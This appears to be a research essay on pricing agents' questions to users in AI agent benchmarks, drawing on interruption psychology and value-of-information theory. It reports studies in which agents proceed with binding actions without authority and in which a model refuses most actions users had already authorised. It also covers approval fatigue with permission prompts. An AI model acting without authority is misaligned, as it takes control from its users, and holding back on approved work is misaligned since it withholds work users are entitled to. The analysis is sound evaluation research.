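# Pricing questions to the user in evaluations of AI agents

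## What counts as a question to the user, and why success scores ignore its cost

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete tasks for a person, its user. A task may take many steps, such as looking up a record, editing a file, sending a message or making a payment. Most requests leave out a detail or do not say how far the agent may go, so the agent must either decide for itself or stop and ask. Asking may prevent a mistake, but it also takes the user's time and attention. People who design evaluations can ignore that burden, cap the number of questions, or subtract from the score for each one. But mistakes do more harm in some tasks than in others, so a fixed penalty per question may not distinguish an agent that asks when it matters from one that is overly cautious.

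Suppose a traveller writes to an airline's agent: "Something has come up on Thursday, please put me on a later flight." The agent finds the reservation and two later flights, one that evening and one on Friday morning. It might now send any of these messages:

- a clarification, which asks for information that the request lacks (Thursday evening or Friday morning?);
- a confirmation, which restates a step the agent is ready to take and waits for a yes (the 19:40 flight, $85 more, on the card on file);
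- a permission request, which asks for authority the user has not given (the airline does not change this kind of ticket, so may the agent cancel it and buy a new one?);
- a status update, which tells the user something and needs no answer (the agent has found the booking and is comparing fares).

A question to the user is any message in which the agent asks for input before going on, so a status update does not count. Confirmations and permission requests overlap, and one message often serves as both. The distinction between missing information and missing authority matters more. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recommend that an agent lacking a required detail ask for that detail by name, and that an agent about to make a binding commitment nobody has approved state the consequences and ask for explicit approval. An agent might guess from past bookings that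 the traveller likes evening flights and be right nine times in ten, but a good guess about what she would allow does not amount to her permission.

Some questions are required by the agent's instructions, while others are discretionary, meaning that the agent chose to ask them. For example, the airline rules in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, require the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A price per question makes sense only for discretionary questions, since otherwise the evaluation would penalize the agent for following its instructions.

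Whether a discretionary question is a good one depends partly on the stakes, meaning how much is lost if the agent acts wrongly. Under the same airline rules, a traveller can always cancel a business-class booking. A traveller with a basic economy ticket cannot change flights and can cancel only in a few circumstances, such as within 24 hours of booking. "Thursday evening or Friday morning?" takes both travellers the same effort to answer, but a wrong guess might cost the business-class traveller very little and the basic economy traveller her whole fare. The value of information is how much the answer should improve the outcome, before subtracting the cost of asking. An agent over-asks when the answer is worth less than that cost, and under-asks when it acts although a question would have been worth it.

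The burden of an agent's questions is the time, effort and disruption they impose on the user. The price is the amount an evaluation subtracts from the agent's score for asking them. The price may not reflect the burden. A question about departure times may take a user five seconds to answer at her desk or pull her out of a meeting, but an evaluation with a price of 0.05 subtracts the same amount in both cases. Research on interrupted work bears on how much that difference matters. An agent shows calibrated deference if it asks more when uncertainty or stakes are high and less when they are low. Timid over-asking is asking often regardless of uncertainty or stakes.

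### What developers want from their models

The large developers warn against both errors. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Five months later, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects the model to fill in details on its own in agentic work while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI has since updated the Spec more than once. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the edition of 29 October 2026 is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The company's release note, relayed in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions revised guidance on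 controlling and communicating side effects. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this edition with the old Spec and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, so the balance between asking and proceeding has probably not changed much.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats waiting as a cost. On long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid stopping, such as asking a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making choices that are easy to reverse. The exception is potentially destructive actions, where pausing for confirmation just beforehand is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to calibrated deference, though the guidance doesn't quantify the trade-off. A benchmark has to assign a numerical cost to each question, and if it leaves questions out of the score, it sets that cost to zero.

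### A test with a simulated user

Testing an agent with real people thousands of times is slow and expensive, so many evaluations have a language model play the user. τ-bench is a widely used example, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives the simulated user a private instruction. In one, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent never sees this instruction. It has the shop's rules and tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and it must learn everything else through conversation. At each step it either calls a tool or writes to the simulated user, who sees the messages but not the tool calls. Yao and colleagues allow it at most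 30 such actions per task.

When the conversation ends, a program computes a reward:

r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1.

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome. The factor r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the user wanted, which for Mei Davis means the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Neither factor depends on the number of questions, so an agent that gets the order right scores 1 whether it asked one question or nine. The expected reward after q questions is just the chance of success, p(q), so an agent tuned to this score should keep asking as long as another question raises p at all. The only constraint on asking is the limit of 30 actions, which matters only on tasks long enough to come near it.

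Success scores also ignore whether the agent asked the questions it was required to ask. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue a return without the explicit confirmation the shop's rules require and still earn the full reward. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that checking the final state is not enough when two runs reach it at very different risk or cost.

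Replacing the person with a model hides the burden further, since a simulated user loses nothing by answering. How closely simulated users resemble people is also disputed. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench, calls them unreliable proxies for human users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human and simulated users on the benchmark's 165 tasks and surveys both on how well the agent did.

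*𝜏²-bench*, Sierra's successor to τ-bench, includes technical-support tasks in which the user has to carry out some of the steps, such as rebooting a phone. Success rates fell by up to 25 points when agents had to guide a user instead of doing everything themselves. Sierra lists as future work a reward for finishing a task "smoothly, politely, and efficiently", which would be a first step towards lowering an agent's score for needless questions.

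### When nobody can answer

In τ-bench, asking a question can help the agent because the simulated user replies. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a much-cited ranking of how well models call tools, has a multi-turn part in which the user's messages are scripted and appear in a fixed order, whatever the model asks. Xuan and colleagues would not call such a dialogue interactive. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) examined how this affects the scores.

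The multi-turn part has 800 items in four categories of 200. Two of the categories test whether a model detects that something is missing. Their designers took a complete item and removed one thing from one turn, either a value the user should have stated or a tool the task requires. The benchmark defines the right response to that turn as a request for clarification or some other reply in words, with no tool call. But the scorer compares the model's calls with a reference list, and it skips that turn because the list is empty. In autumn 2024 the maintainers added a check for such turns and withdrew it eight days later, explaining that they would assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

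In one item, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock. A model that asks which stock gets no credit for asking, and the script supplies the ticker, AAPL, on the next turn whatever the model did. If the model then asks for confirmation before placing the order, it gets no reply, and the item fails because the turn lacks the tool call in the reference. A model that guesses a ticker is not penalized on that turn, although a wrong order can make a later comparison fail.

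Liu and Han re-scored the skipped turn. Because each incomplete item is a copy of a complete one, the same request occurs twice at the same point, once with everything the model needs and once without. They kept the pairs in which the requested step changes something in the simulated world (an order, a booking, a file write) and removed faulty pairs by hand, which left 223 of the 400 incomplete items. For each pair they recorded whether the model attempted a world-changing call on that turn. Their measure is

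decision accuracy = ½ (share of complete turns on which the model acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back).

A model that always acts scores 50, and so does one that always asks.

| Model | Official score on the incomplete items (rank) | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7 (6) | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 (1) |
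| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7 (4) | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 (2) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 (5) | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 (3) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 (2) | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 (4) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 (1) | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 (5) |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0 (3) | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 (6) |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9 (7) | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 (7) |

OpenAI's gpt-5.4 moves from sixth of seven to first, and the official leader drops to fifth. The new order at the top is uncertain. Five models lie within 2.7 points of one another, and gpt-5.4 stays first in 78% of the resamples that Liu and Han drew. The evidence that the two rankings differ is stronger, though seven models are too few to measure the difference precisely.

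An experiment with the prompt supports the same reading. Liu and Han added an instruction telling gpt-5.4 to act at once and not to ask. On turns with a missing value, the model then attempted a world-changing call 22.8% of the time, up from 11.4%. Its decision accuracy hardly moved (up 1.1 points, with an interval that includes zero), because it also acted more often on complete requests. Its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points. The opposite instruction, given to gemma-4-31B-it, improved its decision accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories. Some of gpt-5.4's gain in official scores has little to do with questions. The added text also forbade refusals and told the model to carry out the task, and in about 55% of the items that turned from failure to success, the model had previously gone silent on some later turn.

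Decision accuracy also has a built-in weighting. It counts a needless pause on a complete request the same as a rash action on an incomplete one, and a mistaken share purchase the same as a stray file. It doesn't measure how many questions the model asked or how good they were, which other scores such as Ask-F1 do. For tasks with roughly equal stakes, it tests the choice between acting and asking better than the official score does.

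Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the fault is general and call it compliance bias, an incentive for agents to proceed even when they lack the information or authority to do so safely. They say benchmarks either penalise an agent for pausing or fail to measure whether the pause was appropriate, so guessing is usually at least as good a strategy as asking. Training and product metrics add to this incentive, since human raters tend to prefer confident answers and an agent that asks more looks slower.

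Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's own trial suggests that the incentive does not affect every model in the same way. They ran seven models through 120 simulated scenarios in which the right response was to stop, and 24 in which the user had already authorised the action. With no special safety instruction, GPT-4o failed to stop in 46.7% of the hazardous scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to stop in 38.3% of them, but carried out only 7 of the 24 authorised actions. They describe both patterns as forms of compliance bias, but the term fits the second poorly, because a model that holds back after the user has said yes is not complying too readily. With only 24 authorised cases the exact rate is uncertain, but the same agent can evidently make both errors, and a higher penalty on questions would discourage only the unnecessary holding back.

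## What an interruption costs a person

The penalty for asking a question should depend on how much the question burdens the person who answers it. Suppose the traveller who wanted a later flight has gone back to a spreadsheet when the agent messages her to ask whether she wants Thursday evening or Friday morning. She has to notice the message, read it, recall what she asked for, decide, and reply, then find her place in the spreadsheet again. While the agent waits for her reply, the last seat on the evening flight may sell.

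An agent's log is a time-stamped record of its messages, its tool calls and the user's replies. It captures some parts of an interruption's burden on the user much better than others.

| Part of the burden | What the agent's log shows |
|---|---|
| Noticing the question | Nothing separate from the total gap before the reply |
| Reading it | The length of the message, which allows a rough estimate |
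| Recalling the context | Only how much context the message itself supplied |
| Deciding | Nothing, unless the user writes back for more information |
| Replying | The length of the reply |
| Returning to other work | Nothing, since it happens after the reply |
| Delay while the agent waits | The whole gap between question and reply |

The time between question and reply is the only duration the log records exactly, but it is a poor measure of the burden on the user. If the traveller replies after forty minutes, she might have spent that time comparing fares, or she might have been at lunch. If she replies after five seconds, she might still have lost track of a long calculation. The delay itself matters a lot if the flight leaves tonight, and hardly at all if the agent has other work to do. Much of the experimental research is about how people return to other work after an interruption,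 which the log doesn't record at all.

### Finding one's place again

Psychologists measure how much an interruption disrupts a person's return to a task by its resumption cost, which *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) defines as the difference in time and errors between the first action after an interruption and the same action in an uninterrupted run. Even a five-second interruption slowed people down when Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University gave them a seven-step computer task. According to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009), participants took longer than normal over the next step because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do.

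A common explanation is that an intention fades from memory while the person attends to something else, so it takes longer to revive after a longer break. If that is right, the parts of the burden interact, because a question that takes longer to read and decide also makes the user slower to resume work. A clearly written question shortens both. The typical mistake after a break is to lose track of the sequence and repeat or skip a step. Interruptions often don't affect how well people carry out a step once they have picked the right one.

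The 2025 experiment tested whether the effect of an interruption depends on where in a task it falls. Forty-eight psychology students sorted digits in a fixed sequence of six steps (odd or even, above or below five, and so on). Sometimes a different task interrupted them for two or four seconds before the second, third or fourth step. They had the most difficulty resuming when the interruption came before the third. This partly fits the idea that people remember the sequence as two groups of three and resume more easily between the groups than inside one. But that idea doesn't explain why interruptions before the second step were less disruptive than those before the third, since both points fall inside the first group. A more specific prediction, about sequences in which a step soon recurs, failed.

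In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) used tasks closer to office work than sorting digits. Fifty people each did 18 tasks of about 30 seconds, such as adding four-digit numbers, reading a passage or filling in a registration form. They also did 12 side tasks of about 20 seconds, choosing a title for a news item or deciding what to do with some shares. Both groups did the same total work, but the side tasks appeared in the middle of the main tasks for half of the people and between them for the other half. The group interrupted mid-task needed 3% to 27% more time, made twice as many errors, reported 31% to 106% more annoyance, and had twice the increase in anxiety. Bailey and Konstan conclude that delaying a message by just a few seconds, until the user reaches a boundary between tasks, can remove much of the disruption.

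Adamczyk and Bailey looked for good moments to interrupt a task in *If Not Now, When?* (2004). They had 25 people watch recordings of computer work and mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most people agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that people divided up differently. Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarized video clips and searched the web for a publication. A full-screen news item with a question appeared at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all.

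Annoyance was 56% higher when people were interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration was 49% higher. People also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it chose the best moment. But the timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took or how quickly people got back to it, so a study that measured burden by time alone would have found no sign that the moment mattered. The log recorded only whole seconds and the sample was small, so a short delay could have been missed.

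### Faster work, more stress

Working time can even mislead about whether an interruption does harm. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human-resources manager answering emails after a holiday, with twelve emails in each of three rounds. One round had no interruptions. In the other two, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes, by telephone for half of the people and by instant message for the rest. The supervisor asked either about the subject of the emails (how many employees are in the department today?) or about something unrelated (how many hot dogs do we need for 240 employees?). The working times below exclude the time spent on the interruptions.

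| Average | No interruptions | Same subject | Different subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors in emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1 to 20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People worked faster when interrupted and made no more errors. Their emails were a little shorter, but by fewer than 30 words over a whole round, which probably explains only part of the two minutes saved. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and experience more stress, frustration and effort as a result. An evaluation that measured burden by lost working time would record a negative burden here, as if the interruptions had helped.

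Working time did not differ significantly between the two kinds of interruption, so designers shouldn't assume that a question about the user's current work takes almost none of her time. A question may take less of her time when she is only watching the agent, because she has no other work to return to.

The experiment also has limits as a guide to agents. People had to answer at once, the caller was supposedly their boss, and each round lasted only about 20 minutes. Mark and colleagues could not say whether people would learn to cope or feel worse over a longer period. People who scored higher on openness to experience finished interrupted work sooner, and so, unexpectedly, did those with a greater need for structure. Together, the two traits explained 14% of the variation in completion time.

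### Estimating the cost of a moment

If the burden depends on the moment, a system might estimate it before deciding whether to interrupt. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, worked on this at Microsoft. Their unit is money: how many dollars a user would pay to avoid a particular kind of interruption in a particular state. The expected cost of interruption is

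ECI(D) = Σⱼ p(Iⱼ | E) × u(D, Iⱼ)

where D is the kind of interruption (a telephone call, say, or a silent notice on the screen), Iⱼ is the user's state (low, medium or high cost of interruption), E is everything the computer can observe, and u(D, Iⱼ) is the dollar figure for that interruption in that state.

Suppose a user would pay $4 to avoid an on-screen alert in the high-cost state, $1 in the medium state and 10 cents in the low state. If the evidence makes these states 20%, 30% and 50% likely, the alert's expected cost is 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.05 = $1.15. If she then starts typing fast in a single document and the probabilities change to 90%, 10% and zero, the expected cost rises to $3.70.

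To learn the probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at their desks and had them mark on the video when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They trained a statistical model to predict those marks from the programs in use, the calendar, sounds in the office and whether the person was facing the screen. With about five hours of data from each person, the model predicted the mark correctly 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another. Always guessing each person's most common mark would have been right 53% and 37% of the time.

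These accuracies are probably somewhat too high. The data consisted of two-second slices, and the test slices were chosen at random from the same sessions as the training slices, so many came right next to a slice the model had trained on.

The differences between the two people are more informative. One person's marks changed 202 times in five hours and the other's changed 926 times, or about once every 17 seconds. When Horvitz and Apacible used each person's model to predict the other's marks, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than always guessing the same answer. A model trained on three people, including these two, reached 55% for the first person, which is barely better than guessing, and 66% for the second.

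The models could also forecast when a user would next be easy to interrupt, which would help an agent whose question can wait. The forecast was right 61% of the time for one person, compared with 35% for guessing, but for the other it did little better than guessing (69% compared with 65%). However, few agents have access to a camera, a microphone and a calendar, and a simulated user has no other work to interrupt.

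### Asking people how hard the work was

Since working time reveals so little, researchers often ask people directly. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed at NASA by Hart and Staveland in the 1980s. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Synthetic TLX*. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The original procedure weighted the scales, but researchers now commonly skip the weights and add up the ratings, for a total out of 600.

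The questionnaire has several limitations for pricing questions. People normally fill it in once, at the end, so nobody can trace the score to a particular question. It has no scale for stress or annoyance, so Mark and colleagues added a stress rating, while Adamczyk and Bailey replaced physical demand with annoyance and added the item about respect. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high. Someone rating "the task" may also leave out the harm to whatever else she was doing.

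Kuo and colleagues used NASA-TLX to measure the workload from something close to needless questions. Fifty-four people solved a mystery by asking a chatbot for files of clues, one at a time. In one version, the chatbot began every reply by restating the request, ended with a summary of the file the user had just received, and kept inviting the user to take the next step. The average workload was 314.4, about 14% higher than the 276.5 for a plainer chatbot. The study didn't test the invitations separately from the restatements and summaries, and the chatbot wasn't pausing work of its own until the user replied. Still, the result suggests that small conversational demands add up, even though each takes only seconds to read.

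In the same study, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played a person, going through the same conversations and filling in the questionnaire. In the most accurate set-up, its ratings rose and fell with the human ones (a correlation of 0.83), but its totals were about 40% as high (102.2 for the plain chatbot and 133.2 for the wordy one). An evaluation that used these ratings to measure the burden would price questions far too low. Rescaling the ratings against human data helps, but one correction would not fit every task. In an online-shopping task, the simulated totals were closer to the human level but put the two harder versions of the website in the wrong order.

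Questions can also save the user work. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that first questions the user about a complex task, then turns the answers into one detailed prompt for a language model. The average NASA-TLX workload score was 21.7 with the assistant and 39.6 without it. With the assistant, everyone got a satisfactory result in a single turn with the language model, compared with one to twelve turns unaided. Only four people took part, and Sankar and colleagues call the results exploratory. The assistant also wrote the prompt, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement. If the effect is real, though, an evaluation that counts an assistant's questions but ignores the corrections they make unnecessary will overstate the burden on the user.

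### Approving without reading

A user who has seen fifty prompts may read the next one less carefully than the first. Some of the best data on this comes from coding agents, which often show a permission prompt before they run a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful reader should approve 97% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. In an experiment, however, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and at some point in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal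 rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless from the start. If those who saw the dangerous command late were mostly people who click quickly, some of the fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% came from their habits and not from the number of prompts they had seen. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check. Even so, with a refusal rate of only 17% at the beginning, the prompts cannot have been protecting these testers very well.

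Taken at face value, the fall greatly reduces the value of a prompt. Let q be the chance that a command is harmful, L the damage it would do, and d the chance that the user catches it when prompted. A prompt then prevents an expected loss of d × q × L, so it is worth a burden of b only if the expected loss without it, q × L, is at least b/d. That threshold is about six times the burden when d is 0.17 and twenty times when d is 0.05. A needless prompt therefore does more than take up the user's time if it also makes them less likely to catch a harmful command.

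Many users end up switching the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some time bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Fatigue may not be the reason. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which summarizes an earlier study by the company, reports that the share of sessions with automatic approval of every action rises with experience from roughly 20% to over 40%, but that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

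The user's settings trigger these permission prompts, not the agent's decision to ask, so a price per question would give the model no reason to cause fewer of them unless the evaluation counted them too. It is unclear whether people who click through permission prompts also skim the questions an agent chooses to ask. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to questions with more substance, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

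A realistic estimate of burden would have to account for the person, the moment and the number of questions she has already answered, whereas a fixed penalty per question can at best match the average. The number of earlier questions is the hardest of these to handle, because a user who has stopped reading the questions answers them faster, so the measured time per question falls as her answers become less useful. An evaluation that estimated burden from reply times would then penalize the agent less for the fifty-first question than for the first, even though the agent had worn out the user's attention.

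## When a question is worth its cost

An evaluator who knew exactly what a question costs the user would still need to know what the answer is worth. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this in the 1960s. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) considers a construction company that is bidding for a contract and could pay to learn the lowest competing bid. The company should pay at most the difference between its expected profit if it knows that bid and its expected profit if it has to guess. The same calculation gives the most that a question to the user should cost.

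### Acting now or asking first

Let b be the agent's belief about what the user wants, so that b(θ) is the probability it gives to each possibility θ. Let U(θ, a) be how good action a turns out to be if θ is what she wants. The expected worth of an action is then

EU(a | b) = Σ_θ b(θ) × U(θ, a).

An agent that acts now should take the action with the highest expected worth, so the value of acting now is

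V(b) = max_a EU(a | b).

If the agent asks question q first, it will get some answer y, revise its belief to b_y, and take whichever action is best under the new belief. It does not yet know which answer it will get, so it has to average over them:

V(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) × V(b_y).

The value of information from a question q is VoI(q) = V(b, q) − V(b). The agent should ask q only if VoI(q) is greater than the question's cost, c.

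Subtracting c assumes that the cost of asking and the worth of the outcome are on the same scale and can be added. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) introduces the value of information in a part restricted to problems where this assumption holds. It may hold only roughly for agents. For example, if the last seat might sell while the agent waits for a reply, part of the cost of asking depends on what the seat is worth.

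The rule becomes very simple when the answer is certain to settle the matter. Let e be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, and L the loss from an error, meaning the gap between the right outcome and the wrong one. Acting now falls short of the right outcome by e × L on average, and asking closes that gap. So the agent should ask if

e × L > c.

The traveller wants a later flight, and the agent is 70% sure that she means Thursday evening and not Friday morning. The right booking is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −5. Acting now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, and asking yields 10, so the question is worth 4.5. (This equals the 30% chance of error times 15, the difference in value between the right and wrong bookings.) If the question costs 1, the agent should ask.

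If the stakes were a tenth as large, perhaps because she can switch flights almost for free, the right booking would be worth 1 and the wrong one −0.5. The question would then be worth only 0.45, so at a cost of 1 the agent should just book Thursday, even though it is exactly as unsure as before. With the higher stakes, it should ask unless it is more than about 93% sure. With the lower stakes, it should never ask, because its better guess between two dates is right at least half the time. A single price of 1 gives the right decision in both cases, provided that the rewards reflect the stakes, while no single confidence threshold does.

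The answer may also be unreliable. If the traveller reads carelessly and picks the right date only 90% of the time, asking yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, and the question is worth 3 instead of 4.5. If she is right only 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because her answer is no more accurate than the agent's guess.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a software assistant that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar, ask her, or do nothing. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the points where the lines cross give two thresholds. The assistant should do nothing below the lower threshold, open the calendar above the higher one, and ask in between.

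For instance, if opening the calendar is worth 10 when the user wants it and −5 when she doesn't, and a question costs 1, LookOut should ask when the probability that she wants it is between 10% and 80%. If opening the calendar were worth only 1 or −0.5, and a question still cost 1, asking would never be best. Horvitz also let the utilities vary with the situation, since an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on other work. Users could set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

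### Informative questions that are worth nothing

A question cannot have negative value before its cost is deducted, provided the agent's probabilities are right, because the agent could ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. For any fixed action, expected worth is linear in the agent's beliefs, so the worth of the best action is convex in them. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over the possible answers is at least its value at the current belief. So if questions are free, the value-of-information rule gives an agent no reason to stop asking until the answers stop making a difference.

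A question's value is zero when every possible answer leaves the best action the same. Suppose the agent asks the traveller whether she has anything else on that Friday. A yes would raise the probability of Thursday to 85%, and a no would lower it to 55%. The two answers are equally likely. Either one tells the agent something about her, but booking Thursday remains the best action, worth 7.75 after a yes and 3.25 after a no. These average to 5.5, the same as before the question.

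Many methods for choosing questions would give the Friday question a positive score, because they measure how much uncertainty the answer removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), in bits. Expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, which is about 0.08 bits for this question.

Ranking questions by information gain can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, and a wrong seat would be a loss of 0.2 to her. Asking about the seat removes a full bit of uncertainty and is worth 0.1. Asking about the date removes only 0.88 bits, because the agent already leans towards Thursday, but it is worth 4.5. An agent that maximizes information gain asks about the seat first. *Information Systems in Management Science* recounts that Andrew Vazsonyi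 made the general point in 1979, with an example in which the value of information did not correspond to the uncertainty it removed. The article calls the definition of value straightforward but its application to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

### Letting a language model do the estimating

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tried to apply it by having a language model supply the missing numbers. Their method works without any training. At each turn, the agent

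1. lists the possible things the user might want and gives each a probability;
2. writes a few candidate questions with a closed set of answers, such as yes or no;
3. predicts how a user with each possible intention would answer each question;
4. imagines receiving each answer and estimates the probabilities again;
5. computes the value of each question and subtracts the price c;
6. asks the best question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

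The process stops at a cap on the number of questions if nothing else ends it first. Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold for each task. But someone still has to give the agent the price of a question and the value of a correct result, and real users seldom state either.

The experiments tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, on four tasks. In the first, the agent identifies an animal from a list of 100 by asking yes/no questions. In the second, it diagnoses a patient from a list of 15 diseases, using real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third, it predicts which of three flights a user would choose, given five of her earlier choices. In the fourth, it shops online for someone whose request leaves out details such as size or colour.

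The comparison methods never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever the model judged a question necessary, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 with the value-of-information rule earned a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.49 questions. The fixed-number method needed four questions to earn the same reward.

The animal and diagnosis tasks together form a test of mixed stakes, in which a correct animal is worth 1, a correct diagnosis is worth 10, and every question has the same price. The reported totals imply that Dong and colleagues added the scores from ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before subtracting the price of questions. Using Gemini, they varied the price and, at each price, compared the rule with the best of the other methods, which they found by searching over nine settings.

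| Price per question | Best alternative | Its score | Second-best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information rule | Margin over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 15 questions | 8.10 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.80 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5 questions | 3.65 | Ask until 50% confident | 3.64 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
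| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 5 questions | 0.90 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | 5 questions | −4.60 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

(Dong and colleagues list the 90% threshold twice at a price of 0.02, with two scores, and don't explain why.)

The rule won at the three lower prices and lost at the two highest. The comparison is demanding, since nobody would know in advance which alternative to pick at each price. But the loss at 0.20 is hard to explain that way, because the winning alternative was never to ask. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects a net gain, so on average it can't do worse than an agent that never asks. Gemini probably overestimated what its questions would achieve, although chance may have contributed. That mistake is expensive at 0.20, because five questions about an animal cost as much as the correct animal is worth.

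Dong and colleagues write that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their detailed results show three more cases where it fell slightly short. Two are on the shopping task at a price of 0.05. The third is on the mixed-stakes test at a price of 0.01, where GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the rule and 14.40 when it asked up to 20 questions regardless. When questions are nearly free, it is hard to do much better than asking many of them. The Gemini scores in the detailed results also differ from those in the price comparison (7.38 instead of 8.64 at a price of 0.01, for example), so the exact margins deserve little weight.

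When the price of a question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini halved its questions about animals, from 8.48 to 4.20 per game, but barely reduced those about diagnoses, from 7.63 to 6.99. This is roughly what calibrated deference should look like. On animals, Gemini gave up 0.13 in expected reward per game and saved 0.21 in question costs. On diagnoses, however, accuracy fell from 55% to 50%, which lost 0.5 in expected reward and saved only about 0.03. The drop in accuracy could be noise, but if it isn't, Gemini stopped asking too early on the task where mistakes mattered most.

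At the higher price, GPT-4.1 asked only slightly fewer questions, going from 11.80 to 11.46 about animals and from 8.07 to 7.99 about diagnoses. It may have had little reason to ask fewer, since its questions about animals still earned more on average than the higher price.

The two tasks differ in more than their stakes. One has 100 possible answers and the other has 15, and learning a symptom gives the agent less information than learning that an animal is a mammal. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the reward.

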